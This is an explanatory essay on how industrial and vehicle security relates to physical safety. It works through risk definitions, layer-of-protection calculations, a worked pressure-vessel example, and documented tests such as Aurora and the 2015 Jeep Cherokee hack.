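# Does Securing a System Against Tampering Make It Less Likely to Harm People?

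## Safety, security and tampering: what the question asks

Small industrial computers run the pumps, valves and motors of water utilities, power stations and factories, and many take instructions over a network. In late August 2026, foreign hackers got into the equipment of two private water utilities in Colorado, each serving fewer than 200 people. They changed the pumping cycles and disabled alarms and remote access, according to the Reuters report *Foreign hackers targeted Colorado water systems in August, governor's office says* (Vicens, 2026). The utilities dealt with the problem themselves, and the governor's office knew of no effect on water quality or public safety.

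Engineers and regulators often say that a machine cannot be safe unless it is secure. The Colorado pumps were not secure that month, but as far as the state knew, nobody was harmed. Whether the pumps were still unsafe depends partly on how "unsafe" is defined and partly on the equipment between the altered settings and the customers.

### What the words mean

The standard vocabulary of safety comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, wrote for people who draft safety standards. Harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and ISO/IEC reject the popular idea that "safe" means protected from every hazard. They tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society", so two assessors can agree on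 every fact about a pump and still disagree about whether it is safe.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In a plant, it is usually a state the equipment can get into, such as excess pressure in a vessel or a tank about to overflow, and that state may pass without hurting anyone. A state counts as a hazard whatever causes it. Rising pressure endangers the same people whether a valve has stuck or an intruder has changed a setting.

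Security is the protection of a system against deliberate interference, theft of data or denial of use. The *safety* (2013) entry in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside", whereas security guards the system against threats from outside or from insiders who misuse their position. The same entry notes that many languages have only one word for both. German, for example, uses *Sicherheit*.

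Tampering is an unauthorised change to a system's software, settings, data, inputs or hardware. The *tampering* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary adds that the act must be intentional, which excludes a technician's mistake. *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the broader term "attack" for any attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system's integrity. An attack that fails or only copies files is not tampering, because tampering requires a change to the system.

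The two disciplines grew up apart. Safety engineering began with things that break. Bearings wear out, relays stick and operators misread gauges, and engineers can count such failures over the years and put a rate on each. A second pump then helps a great deal, because two pumps seldom fail on the same day by chance. Security deals with people who choose what to break, and someone who has learned the password of one pump controller can try it on the backup a minute later. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) accordingly cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. (Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical processes, as opposed to office computers; NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide in January.)

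The two fields also estimate likelihood differently. For accidents, NIST advises using historical and empirical data. For attacks, it advises judging the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. An analyst cannot simply add the two estimates, because the first method can yield a frequency while the second is closer to an intelligence assessment.

For a long time this mattered little, since industrial controllers sat on isolated networks and used their makers' proprietary protocols. Cheap standard networking ended the isolation, but the equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for an office computer. Professional habits have been slower to change. In *Fundamental Challenges of Cyber-Physical Systems Security Modeling*, Bakirtzis, Ward and colleagues (2020) still described the overlap between security and safety as narrow, although attackers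 could by then cause accidents on purpose. (A cyber-physical system is one in which computers sense and control physical equipment.) *An Ontological Metamodel for Cyber-Physical System Safety, Security, and Resilience Coengineering* (2020) criticizes the opposite oversight, saying that people often choose security measures without considering whether they could reduce safety.

### How a controlled process works

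In a chemical plant, a pump might feed a pressurised vessel. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches pumps, valves and motors. The controller compares the reading with its set points. In this example, with invented figures, it starts the pump below 3 bar and stops it at 5 bar. To do either, it sends a command to an actuator, here the switch on the pump's motor. The pressure changes, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. Each cycle lasts from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

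An operator watches the loop on a display, which engineers can also use to change the set points. If the pressure reaches 6 bar, an alarm sounds and the operator has time to act. At 7 bar, a safety instrumented system takes over. This separate automatic system has its own sensor, logic and means of cutting the pump's power, and its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state. At 8 bar, the pressure lifts a spring-loaded relief valve, which vents the vessel without a computer. At any point, a worker can read a dial on the vessel wall and close a valve by hand. Engineers call each independent barrier between a fault and harm a protection layer.

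A stranger on the network can reach some of these parts and not others.

| Part | Within reach of a network? |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Often only indirectly: an intruder can falsify the reading on its way to the controller or inside it |
| Controller | Yes, if it has a network connection; on some models a physical key switch blocks changes to the program |
| Actuator | Through the controller's commands |
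| Operator display and digital alarms | Yes: an intruder can blank them, silence them or feed them false values |
| Safety instrumented system | Not if it stands alone; possibly, if it shares a network or components with the controller |
| Relief valve, rupture disc, dial gauge | No |
| Hand-operated valve or breaker | No, but somebody has to get to it |

Design practice has changed most for the safety instrumented system. Designers once kept it physically separate from the rest of the controls. Some modern products combine the two so that the safety system can pass information to the controller, and NIST warns that a sophisticated attacker who compromises such an installation could gain access to both. Safety instrumented systems are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes, but a water utility with 200 customers may well rely on alarms, simple mechanical devices and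 a worker who drives to the site.

Mechanical layers also have limits. A relief valve protects only against the hazard it was designed for, so it will vent excess pressure but do nothing about a wrong dose of chlorine. Manual control is slower, especially when the operator has to drive to a remote site. Even so, these unconnected parts can affect how much damage an intrusion does. After a run of intrusions at American water utilities in July 2026, the FBI and EPA reported in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that the extent of the damage depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether the utility could switch to manual operation.

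The physics of a process can also give some protection. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020) simulated different attack actions on a model of a physical process. Some produced no hazard, and where a hazard did arise, it could take time to develop, leaving room to cancel the attack's effect. The model was limited to disturbances within the system's operating limits, which an attack on several units at once might exceed. The extra time also helps little if the operator sees nothing wrong, and the paper describes most successful attacks on such systems as covert, falsifying the operator's display while they act on the process. A dial gauge that no computer can alter is therefore still useful.

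### Which failures of security can injure someone

Security specialists traditionally ask for three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means data and programs stay as authorised people left them, and availability means the system works when someone needs it. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2017), a survey of the field, adds safety as a requirement for systems that act on the physical world.

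Breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability have very different effects on the pressure vessel. An intruder who only reads the pressure does not change it. One who raises the stop point from 5 bar to 50 has attacked integrity, and the controller will now drive the process towards a hazard while working exactly as programmed. One who locks the operator out has attacked availability, which may cause no harm for days, until an ordinary fault occurs and nobody can see it or respond. In the July intrusions, the attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, and utilities lost both monitoring and control. Some also lost water pressure, and the FBI and EPA pointed out that low pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

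Confidentiality still matters indirectly, since stolen passwords and plant drawings make later tampering easier, but it dominates older definitions of security. The US federal definition of "adequate security", which appears in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, bases the level of protection on the harm that would follow from loss, misuse or modification of *information*. For operational technology, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and treats even a momentary outage as potentially unacceptable.

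### Who does the tampering

Firewalls and strong passwords are meant mainly to stop outsiders, who have no right of access. An insider, such as an employee or a contractor, already has a password, so measures against insiders have to limit what one person can change, or at least record the changes.

Suppliers deliver the hardware, the software updates and often the installation, and the customer's defences are designed to let these through. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) cites ShadowHammer, an operation that spread malicious patches through the computer maker ASUS's update channel, signed with the company's genuine key. A supplier can also expose customers without meaning to. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups from third parties, so an attack that worked at one site could work at many others.

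Tampering by owners is harder to classify because they are entitled to access the system. When a plant manager bypasses a shutdown system to keep production going, or a driver rewrites a car's engine software, the change is unauthorised only under the manufacturer's rules, regulations or the law. Safety engineers met this problem long before computers, and ISO/IEC observe that even well-designed guards and protective devices "can fail or be violated". Their answer is to design the hazard out where possible, and to rely on guards only where that is impracticable. A measure that keeps strangers out of a controller may do nothing to stop its owner, so evidence about one kind of tampering does not apply to another.

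### Three claims in one slogan

"Not secure, therefore not safe" can mean that security is *necessary* for safety: no system is safe unless it is secure. The usual argument is that whoever can change a machine's settings can make it do anything it is physically able to do. Bakirtzis and colleagues write more cautiously that security violations "can cause hazards", which allows for cases where they don't, such as the pressure vessel. If the relief valve can vent the pump's full flow, an intruder with complete command of the controller still cannot burst the vessel, so the risk of a burst may remain tolerable even though the controller is insecure. A defender of the claim could answer that the vessel and valve together are secure against that harm. But this uses "secure" to mean "such that no attack can cause intolerable harm", which makes the claim true by definition.

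Security can help make a system safe, but it is not sufficient. A controller that nobody can break into will still carry out a mistaken program, and a corroded pressure vessel can burst no matter who has access to the system. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* describes security as "merely a tool" towards safe operation, which seems right.

The remaining claim is that a given security measure, on a given class of systems, has the *net effect* of lowering expected harm, which is the sum of each bad outcome's probability times its severity. The net effect is the harm the measure prevents minus the harm it causes, for instance when a password delays an operator in an emergency. Both sets of guidance address this trade-off. ISO/IEC ask for care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one. NIST are stricter: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."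 Taken literally, that rule would forbid a lock that prevented ten injuries and caused one, even though its net effect would be fewer injuries.

Only the net-effect claim is much use to someone with data, because it names a measure, a population and an outcome, and the data can count against it. The other two are about all systems, so a single counterexample refutes them unless their defenders adjust a definition.

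A good test would compare plants that have the measure with otherwise similar plants that lack it, over the same period. Ideally, plants would be assigned the measure at random, because owners who spend money on security probably also maintain their relief valves. If that isn't possible, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at plants that adopt the measure with the change at plants that don't. Either comparison would overstate the measure's benefit if attackers moved on to the unprotected plants. The outcome should be injury and damage from every cause, since harm caused by a security measure will usually look like an ordinary accident. Counting intrusions is a poor substitute, because blocking harmless intrusions doesn't reduce injury or damage, and plants with better logs will record more of the intrusions that occur.

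Detecting an effect on injuries directly would take a very large study. If tampering injures someone at one plant in 1,000 each year and a security measure halves that rate, a study would need about 47,000 plant-years of observation in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If ordinary accidents also injure someone at one plant in 100 each year, and the study counts those injuries too, as the test requires, the figure rises to roughly 675,000. Researchers therefore tend to measure something easier to observe, such as whether an attack can produce a hazard on a test bench or how often intruders get in. Each of these covers only one step between an open network port and an injured person, so researchers have to combine the steps in a calculation to estimate the effect on injuries.

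## The theoretical case: from the argument to a risk calculation

Engineers in hazardous industries have combined steps like these for decades, though mostly for accidents. They often present the result in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Railways, offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants all need one. The slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe" comes from people who write and review safety cases, and is mainly a complaint about what those documents leave out.

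### The argument in premises

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, made the complaint at a conference on resilient systems, and Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety* (2016), repeated it for a wider readership. (Bloomfield founded Adelard, a consultancy that sells this kind of assessment.) The computer scientist Gernot Heiser (2020), in *No Safety without (Cyber-)Security!*, reached much the same conclusion from the study of operating systems. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

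1. The authors of a safety case assume that components behave as specified, apart from occasional failures at known rates, and that separate protection layers fail independently.
2. They take those rates from accidents and wear, because that is where the data are.
3. Someone with access to a system can make a component depart from its specification on purpose, and can do so to several layers in one operation.
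4. If anyone hostile can get access, then, harm can arise in ways that the rates do not cover.
5. A safety case that ignores attack is therefore incomplete.

Heiser gives most of the support for the third premise. Safety engineers traditionally treat faults as random, rare and independent, which suits bearings and relays. He argues that software faults are none of these. A program that fails on a certain sequence of inputs will fail on it every time, so an attacker who learns the sequence can trigger the fault at will. Software faults are also common. Heiser's rule of thumb is one to five per thousand lines of code, or 0.3 in unusually good software, so a network program of 100,000 lines would have roughly 30 to 500. Attackers can also exploit several faults in sequence. In a car, someone who breaks into the entertainment network can then attack the gateway between it and the network that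 carries the driving controls.

Many of those faults will be useless to an attacker, and Heiser does not estimate how many. But the argument holds if there is even one usable route from the network to something dangerous.

Bloomfield and his co-authors went claim by claim through a skeleton safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump to see what would have to change in an actual case. The hazards stayed the same, but the judgement of how likely each one was to end in an accident changed because the threat was no longer "benevolent".

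Some claims that had looked routine became hard to support. One was that the device a hospital receives is equivalent to the one the evaluators tested, which now depends on everyone who handled it in between. Another was that a device that is safe today will still be safe in ten years. Engineers normally defend that claim with data on wear, but attackers' skills and tools improve while the device stays the same, so its defences weaken even if nothing wears out. The evidence also came into question, because a compromised software tool could insert malicious code or omit findings from a test report.

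### Where the argument stops

The fifth premise is about a document, the safety case, so it can't by itself establish the slogan's claim about a machine. A pump with an incomplete safety case hasn't been shown to be safe, but it may still be safe. A defender of the slogan also needs the premise that the omitted risk is large enough to make the total risk intolerable. Whether that is true depends on the plant and can't be determined from the argument.

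The extra premise is false for some plants, as it is for the vessel with a full-flow relief valve. It is also false where no attacker can get access, though Netkachova and Bloomfield warn that the "air gap" supposed to separate a safety system from outside networks is often a myth.

Claims that an attacker *can* get in need checking too. In 2013 the security researcher Hugo Teso used an Android phone to steer an aircraft in a flight simulator. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that this would not have worked on certified flight systems, because neither the simulated use nor the modelled environment was realistic.

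A weaker version of the conclusion still holds despite these exceptions. Every safety case for a computer-controlled hazard should address attack, even if only in a sentence explaining why no attack could cause the harm. This requirement matters because certification has not always enforced it. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) observed in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that a product could pass its safety certification while remaining open to attacks that could cause an accident.

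The argument also does not imply that security is sufficient for safety. Heiser recommends building critical devices on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. In a pacemaker, such a kernel could stop an attacker who has taken over the radio software from reaching the part that paces the heart, but it could not detect that a doctor had chosen the wrong pacing rate.

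### Four ways in which safety and security interact

So far the question has been whether safety depends on security. That is one of four possible relations between the two that Kriaa (2016) lists in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*. Kriaa credits the list to the engineer Piètre-Cambacédès. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, trace it to a 2010 paper that Piètre-Cambacédès wrote with Bouissou.

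*Conditional dependency* means that one property requires the other. For example, trains are safe only if the signalling system is secure against tampering. Kriaa also gives an example of security depending on safety. After an accident, safety alarms may take priority on the operators' screens and displace the alerts that would have revealed an intruder.

*Mutual reinforcement* means that a measure taken for safety also improves security, or the reverse. Industrial devices often attach a short checksum to each message so that the receiver can detect transmission errors. But an attacker can alter the message and recompute the checksum. A message authentication code does the same job using a secret key, so it detects forgery as well as errors caused by electrical noise, and the designer can drop the checksum.

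*Antagonism* is a conflict between safety and security requirements. The standard example is an exit door, which people need unlocked in a fire but locked against burglars. Kriaa repeats a story about a European luxury car that thieves targeted unusually often. Its designers had made the doors unlock if the car rolled over. The car detected a rollover by the weight on its roof, and thieves found that they could get in by jumping on it.

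*Independence* means that a measure does not affect the other property. A second, identical controller protects against a component wearing out, but it has the same software flaws as the first. Sun, Chen and colleagues give explosion-proofing as another example in *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (2024). Kriaa thinks these cases are worth identifying because people too easily assume that a safety review will also find security risks.

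Each label applies to a particular measure in a particular situation, and can change if either changes. Li and Hankin illustrate this with an imaginary pipeline on which a pump and a valve must both switch off when a sensor reports abnormal pressure. If an attacker jams the connections that carry the normal shutdown command, a backup "reflex" action still protects the pipe. But then someone installs a security patch that accidentally blocks the reflex.

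An engineer who knows how safety and security are related still has to work out how much the relation matters. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, surveyed 14 methods for modelling safety and security together and concluded that the interaction was "still ill-understood". Most of the methods joined existing diagrams of failures to existing diagrams of attacks. None added a new way of representing the interactions or a new measure of the trade-offs. For the exit door, the engineer wants to know how often fires and burglaries happen, and whether a bar that opens the door only from inside would deal with both.

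### Layer-of-protection analysis

The process industries have a well-established method for calculating the risk of accidents, called layer-of-protection analysis. The analyst lists the hazards and the events that could set each one off. For each event, the analyst multiplies its yearly frequency by the probability of failure on demand of every layer between it and harm, then adds up the products for each hazard. If the sum exceeds the target for that hazard, the plant needs another layer, usually a safety instrumented system reliable enough to bring the sum down to the target.

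*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) works through a case on a test bed at Qatar University, where a real industrial control system ran a simulated chemical reactor. The hazard was an overflow that could kill two or more people, and the target was at most one such overflow in a million years. Tantawy and colleagues assumed that the control system failed once in ten years, that the dike around the reactor failed to contain a spill one time in 100, and that operators failed to isolate the reactor by hand one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one uncontained overflow per 10,000 years. Other starting events, such as misaligned valves, raised the figure to 1.13 per 10,000 years. To reach the target, the safety system could therefore fail no more than once in 113 demands.

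Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if the layers fail independently. For physical faults that is a fair assumption, because the industry's safety standard strongly recommends separate sensors, computers, valves and power supplies for the control system and the safety system. But many plants keep a data link between the two, because each needs readings from instruments connected to the other. An attacker can use the link. Tantawy and colleagues distinguish a *direct* attack on the safety system from a *pivot*, in which the attacker first takes over the control system and then exploits the safety system's trust in it. If *a* is the probability that a direct attack succeeds, *b* the probability that an attack on the control system succeeds, and *c* the probability of then crossing the link, the chance that the safety system falls to an attacker is

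*a* + *bc* − *abc*.

The last term avoids double-counting cases where both routes succeed. If the link is absent or perfectly secure, *c* is zero and only the direct attack remains.

Cyber LOPA is layer-of-protection analysis with these terms included. In the reactor case, attacks on the control system alone made little difference. If the safety system was perfectly secure, the requirement tightened only from one failure in 113 demands to one in 117. When Tantawy and colleagues allowed a direct attack on the safety system to succeed with probability 0.003 and a pivot with probability 0.043, the requirement tightened to one in 500. An engineer who ignored attacks would therefore have bought a safety system that could fail more than four times as often as this requirement allows.

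In the paper's equations, once the probability of a successful direct attack exceeds about 0.0067, these attacks alone exceed the allowed risk, and even a safety system that never broke down would miss the target. Below that limit, designers can trade security against reliability. In one illustrative revision of the design, better protection of the link cut the pivot probability to 0.03, but the direct-attack probability rose to 0.004. The requirement tightened to one in 643, and the revised system, at one in 600, no longer met it.

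These figures illustrate the method and are not measurements of reactors. The team based its attack probabilities on its own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities, and acknowledged that there are no agreed data like those engineers have for equipment failures. Small errors in these probabilities matter, because a change of 0.001 in the probability of a direct attack altered the required reliability by about 15 per cent when the attack probabilities were low and by about 80 per cent near the limit.

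Tantawy and colleagues assume that the dike and the operators are independent of both computer systems. This is reasonable for the dike but probably too generous for the operators, because an intruder who falsifies what their screens show may also stop them from acting as a layer of protection. The operators account for a factor of ten in the reactor calculation.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows where the risk comes from. Take the pressurised vessel described earlier, but without its relief valve. A fault in the controls starts to over-pressurise it once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100. The expected rate of bursts from accidents is

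0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that intruders enter the plant's network once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. In one intrusion out of ten, they gain control of the pump and silence the alarm. Having got that far, they have a one-in-ten chance of disabling the shutdown system as well. In the other nine cases the shutdown system is untouched, but it may still fail by itself one time in 100. The rate of bursts from attacks is

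0.05 × 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000545 a year, or 5.45 in 10,000.

Intrusions in this plant are half as frequent as accidental faults, and nine out of ten have no effect, but they cause more than five times as many bursts. Nearly all of the excess arises because intruders might disable the shutdown system. If they could not tamper with it, intrusions would add only 0.5 in 10,000 to the probability of a burst.

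An engineer might therefore isolate the shutdown system from the rest of the network. Suppose this cuts an intruder's chance of disabling it from 0.1 to 0.01. In a second version, the isolation also deprives operators of some information, so they miss twice as many alarms. The table compares both versions with a plant that has no isolation but does have a mechanical relief valve, which fails once in 100 demands.

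| Arrangement | Bursts from accidents, per 10,000 years | Bursts from attacks, per 10,000 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | 1.00 | 5.45 | 6.45 |
| Shutdown system isolated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Isolated, but operators miss twice as many alarms | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Original plant with relief valve | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Isolation removes more than two-thirds of the risk, and it is still worth having if it doubles the number of missed alarms. The relief valve cuts the original risk a hundredfold, because the vessel can burst only if the valve fails, and no computer can affect the valve. But the valve doesn't make the plant more secure. An intruder would still find an open network and weak passwords, and could still stop production or spoil a batch, but could rarely burst the vessel.

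### When a security measure does more good than harm

The table suggests a general condition for a positive net effect. For isolating the shutdown system, it is

*λg*(1 − *s*)(*d* − *d′*) > *fs*(*m′* − *m*).

On the left, *λ* is the number of intrusions a year, *g* the chance that an intruder takes over the pump and silences the alarm, and *s* the chance that the shutdown system fails by itself. The chance that the intruder disables the shutdown system is *d* before the measure and *d′* after it. On the right, *f* is the number of accidental faults a year, and *m* and *m′* are the chances that an operator misses the alarm before and after the measure. The factor (1 − *s*) appears because disabling the shutdown system makes no difference when it would have failed anyway.

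With the numbers above, isolation prevents 4.46 bursts in 10,000 years and causes 1.00, a net reduction of 3.46. By the same formula, operators could miss up to 54 per cent of alarms, instead of the 10 per cent used above, before isolation did more harm than good. If they miss 20 per cent, isolation is worthwhile as long as intruders enter the network more often than about once in 89 years.

The result is more fragile if the security measure affects the shutdown system. For example, technicians may have used the data link to notice a failing sensor, and without it they would find the fault only at the annual test. With missed alarms back at one in ten, the whole benefit of isolation is lost if the shutdown system's failure rate rises from one in 100 demands to about four in 100, because that system is the last barrier on every path, accidental or hostile. A security measure that interferes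 with the last barrier therefore needs closer scrutiny than one that inconveniences people earlier on.

The formula treats every burst as equally bad, but in a real plant an attacker might wait until the building is full. If severities differ, the engineer has to compare expected harm instead of counting bursts. The measure may also cause harm unrelated to the vessel, for example by locking a technician out of the fire pumps. That harm belongs on the right-hand side as well.

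This second complication affects the choice between the relief valve and isolation. If every harm in the condition would come through a burst vessel, fitting the valve divides both sides by 100, and isolation still has a tiny net benefit. But the valve does not reduce harm that arises in other ways, so a security measure that was well worth having before may become harmful overall in a plant with a good relief valve, because it has little left to prevent.

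Engineers can make the comparison without numbers. *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) describes a team that rated the options for protecting a ship's engine control as high, medium or low in probability and impact. The team chose a lock on the room over a password that might have shut the crew out in an emergency. Such ratings are enough when one option is plainly better, but engineers can't use them to tell whether a measure's large benefit outweighs a large drawback.

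### Can anyone put a number on an attacker?

The weakest figure in the worked example is the 0.05 intrusions a year. Accidental faults have a fairly stable frequency because the same causes keep operating. The same grade of steel, for example, corrodes at much the same rate next year. The frequency of attacks is less stable because an intelligent attacker chooses when to act, learns from failures and reads about other people's successes. Asplund and colleagues point out that attackers use methods that do not appear in historical data. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) go further, writing in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* that quantitative safety evaluations "no longer make sense" once security enters them, because attacks and faults have probabilities of different orders of magnitude. That reason is unconvincing by itself, since one can add a large number to a small one, and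 the instability of attack rates is a more serious problem.

Attackers also respond to the defence. The formula keeps the intrusion rate constant when the engineer isolates the shutdown system, but intruders might move to another plant or look for a different way to cause the same damage. A single published exploit can also raise the rate overnight at every plant with the same controller, and a long-run average does not show that those plants' risks rise together.

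The uncertainty can change the decision. If the true rate is 0.005 a year rather than the assumed 0.05, the version of isolation that doubles missed alarms would *raise* the total from about 1.5 to 2.1 bursts in 10,000 years. An engineer who doesn't know which rate is right therefore can't say whether that measure makes the plant safer.

Tantawy and colleagues try to make part of the estimate possible by dividing attackers into insiders and outsiders. For insiders, they suggest using the number of employees with access to each part of the network and their working hours. This counts the people who could attack, but the analyst still has to guess how many would. For outsiders, they concede that an accurate rate is impossible to estimate. They propose either using a probability distribution based on features such as whether the company is well known, or testing how much the result changes with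 the assumed rate.

Another approach is to leave out the intrusion rate and calculate the *conditional* risk, the chance of harm given that an intrusion has happened. In the worked example, an intrusion bursts the vessel about one time in 92 in the original plant and about one time in 500 with the shutdown system isolated. That comparison holds however often intrusions happen. Netkachova and Bloomfield similarly recommend that engineers state their claims relative to "design-basis" attacks, the attacks that the designers undertake to withstand. The user then knows what the claim covers, although Bloomfield and colleagues admit that attacks beyond the design basis are the harder problem.

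An engineer can use conditional risk alone to choose between two security measures with the same side effects. It isn't enough for deciding whether a measure with side effects is worth having, because that means comparing harm per intrusion with accidents per year. The engineer doesn't need to know the actual intrusion rate to make that decision, only whether it is above or below the break-even point of once in 89 years. This may be easy to judge for a plant with its controls on the open internet.

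In scenario analysis, analysts work out what an attacker could do before considering how often it might happen. Hänninen and colleagues applied this method to a system of vehicles for an underground mine, some of which an operator above ground could drive remotely while dust and gas from blasting still made the tunnels dangerous. They first analysed the hazards as the machinery safety standard prescribes, then added deliberate misuse to the list of possible causes. They report that they "quite easily" found hazards that the standard analysis had missed, along with new ways of reaching known ones. They had no attack statistics and needed none to find the hazards. However, they ranked the hazards with the standard's scheme, which requires the anticipated rate and probability of each, so they had to estimate frequency by judgement.

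Heiser's answer is that, unless there is proof to the contrary, the engineer should assume the fault exists, the attacker is already on the device and the effect will be as damaging as possible. In the worked example, every intrusion then succeeds against everything connected to the network. Each intrusion bursts the vessel if there is no relief valve, and one in 100 does if there is. The engineer can calculate this bound without estimating the attacker's skill, and it draws attention to layers that no attacker can reach.

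The method is crude, though. Under its worst-case assumption, isolation that cuts the intruder's chances from 0.1 to 0.01 counts for nothing, while unplugging the cable counts in full, so the method would reject many measures that probably help. Even the valve's one in 100 chance of failure needs care, because it comes from experience with occasional demands, and an intruder who controls the pump can keep forcing the pressure up. If each demand were an independent trial, the chance of at least one failure in 100 demands would be 63 per cent, although somebody might notice the noise and switch off the pump by hand first.

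## Tests on cars, generators and medical devices

Heiser assumes, as a worst case, that the attacker is already on the device. Many security tests start from the same position, with testers giving themselves access to a machine and finding out what they can make it physically do. In other tests, they also try to get in from outside.

### A generator and a small water plant

A generator has to turn in step with the power grid before a circuit breaker can safely connect the two. If the breaker closes while they are out of step, the grid wrenches the generator's shaft into step. Engineers already knew that this could wreck a machine. In March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory ran a project called Aurora for the US Department of Homeland Security to show that someone could do it on purpose with a computer.

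The machine was a 27-ton diesel generator. From a laptop, the testers commanded a protective relay, which controls the breaker, to disconnect the generator and reconnect it out of step with the grid. They did this several times, according to EPRI, the US power industry's research institute. The forces damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling between engine and generator, according to the engineer Joe Weiss in Control Global's *18 years later* (2025). The test lasted three minutes. Waltman's *Aurora*, which draws on released government files, reports that the test took almost a year to plan and the project cost more than two million dollars.

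The laboratory's account, Hiller's *Celebrating INL's legacy of innovation* (2025), attributes the damage to "malicious software commands". But Weiss wrote in *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (Control Global, 2020) that the testers added no software to the relay and only used functions it already had. He cites the person who designed the test and is probably right, in which case a scan for malicious software would have found nothing.

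The Aurora testers left on the automatic protection that disconnects a generator when something goes wrong, according to *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, a 2013 Power Magazine article that Weiss co-wrote with other people working on a remedy. Zeller (2010) explains in *Myth or Reality* why the protection didn't help. Protective relays wait briefly before they act so that a passing disturbance doesn't disconnect a healthy generator. This delay makes sense for accidents, but an attack can do its damage during it. Aurora is stronger evidence than most demonstrations because it tested a protection layer as well as the machine.

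There was less agreement about the remedy. Zeller, who worked for the relay maker Schweitzer, recommended that relays check for synchronism wherever two parts of the grid can join, or that breakers wait before reclosing. Many of these changes were cheap. The *Power Magazine* article said that only an extra hardware device would close the gap. Schweitzer was one of two suppliers of the device, which cost up to a few thousand dollars. NERC (2010), the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, said there was "no single answer". It had notified the industry in June 2007, and in October 2010 it issued a recommendation and asked for progress reports every six months. But utilities did not have to follow the recommendation, and by 2013 only two were installing the hardware. They were doing so partly to test whether the devices might make the grid less reliable, as one utility's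 study had suggested.

The remedy could be useful even if nobody attacks, because a switching error can cause the same damage, according to EPRI. Weiss describes a US data centre where the local utility's equipment reconnected out of step and damaged the cooling system's motors. The records were too poor to show whether it was deliberate.

Weiss also quotes a 2019 report by Dragos, an industrial security company, which called an Aurora-like attack "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible". A participant in the original test thought any competent protection engineer could do it, "if provided access and the desire to do so". These views are compatible if the engineer is an insider and Dragos had outsiders in mind. In 2016, a team from the company Mission Secure that had no background in grid operations quickly took control of a modern relay and locked its operators out. But the team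 had bought the relay, so it did not show that an outsider could reach one in a working substation.

Few laboratories can afford to wreck a generator, so researchers also build small plants that they can attack repeatedly. A well-known one at the Singapore University of Technology and Design treats about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. In an experiment published in 2016, its researchers ran the plant normally for seven days and then attacked it 36 times over the next four. Some attacks falsified a tank's level reading to try to make the tank overflow or run dry while the controller registered a normal level. The data are useful for testing attack alarms because researchers know when each attack began. However, the attackers started with access to the plant's network, and the plant did not supply water to a town.

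### From the dashboard to the mobile network

In 2010, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego plugged a laptop into the diagnostic port under a car's dashboard. Scientific American later reported that they could disable the brakes, brake individual wheels and stop the engine, whatever the driver did. Critics replied that anyone with that kind of access could just cut a cable.

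The same universities answered them in 2011 by breaking into cars from a distance, through routes that included the built-in mobile connection, Bluetooth and a music file. They then made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart respond to a single command, which a person cutting cables could not do. For safety, the command only sounded a chime. The team considered a mass attack on brakes highly speculative, since nobody knew of any real attack on a car. It presented the work to a National Academies committee studying unintended acceleration.

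The researchers did not name the car. Two security specialists, Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller, then did similar work, again with physical access, and named the models, a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. Toyota responded that its concern was remote attacks and that it believed its systems were secure against them. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how the two then compared the designs of many vehicles on paper, picked three that seemed to offer an attacker the fewest obstacles, and bought one of them, a 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

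They hacked into the Jeep over the mobile phone network, through its radio and touch-screen unit, without touching the car. On a test drive with the magazine *Wired*, they disabled the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch beside the highway, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

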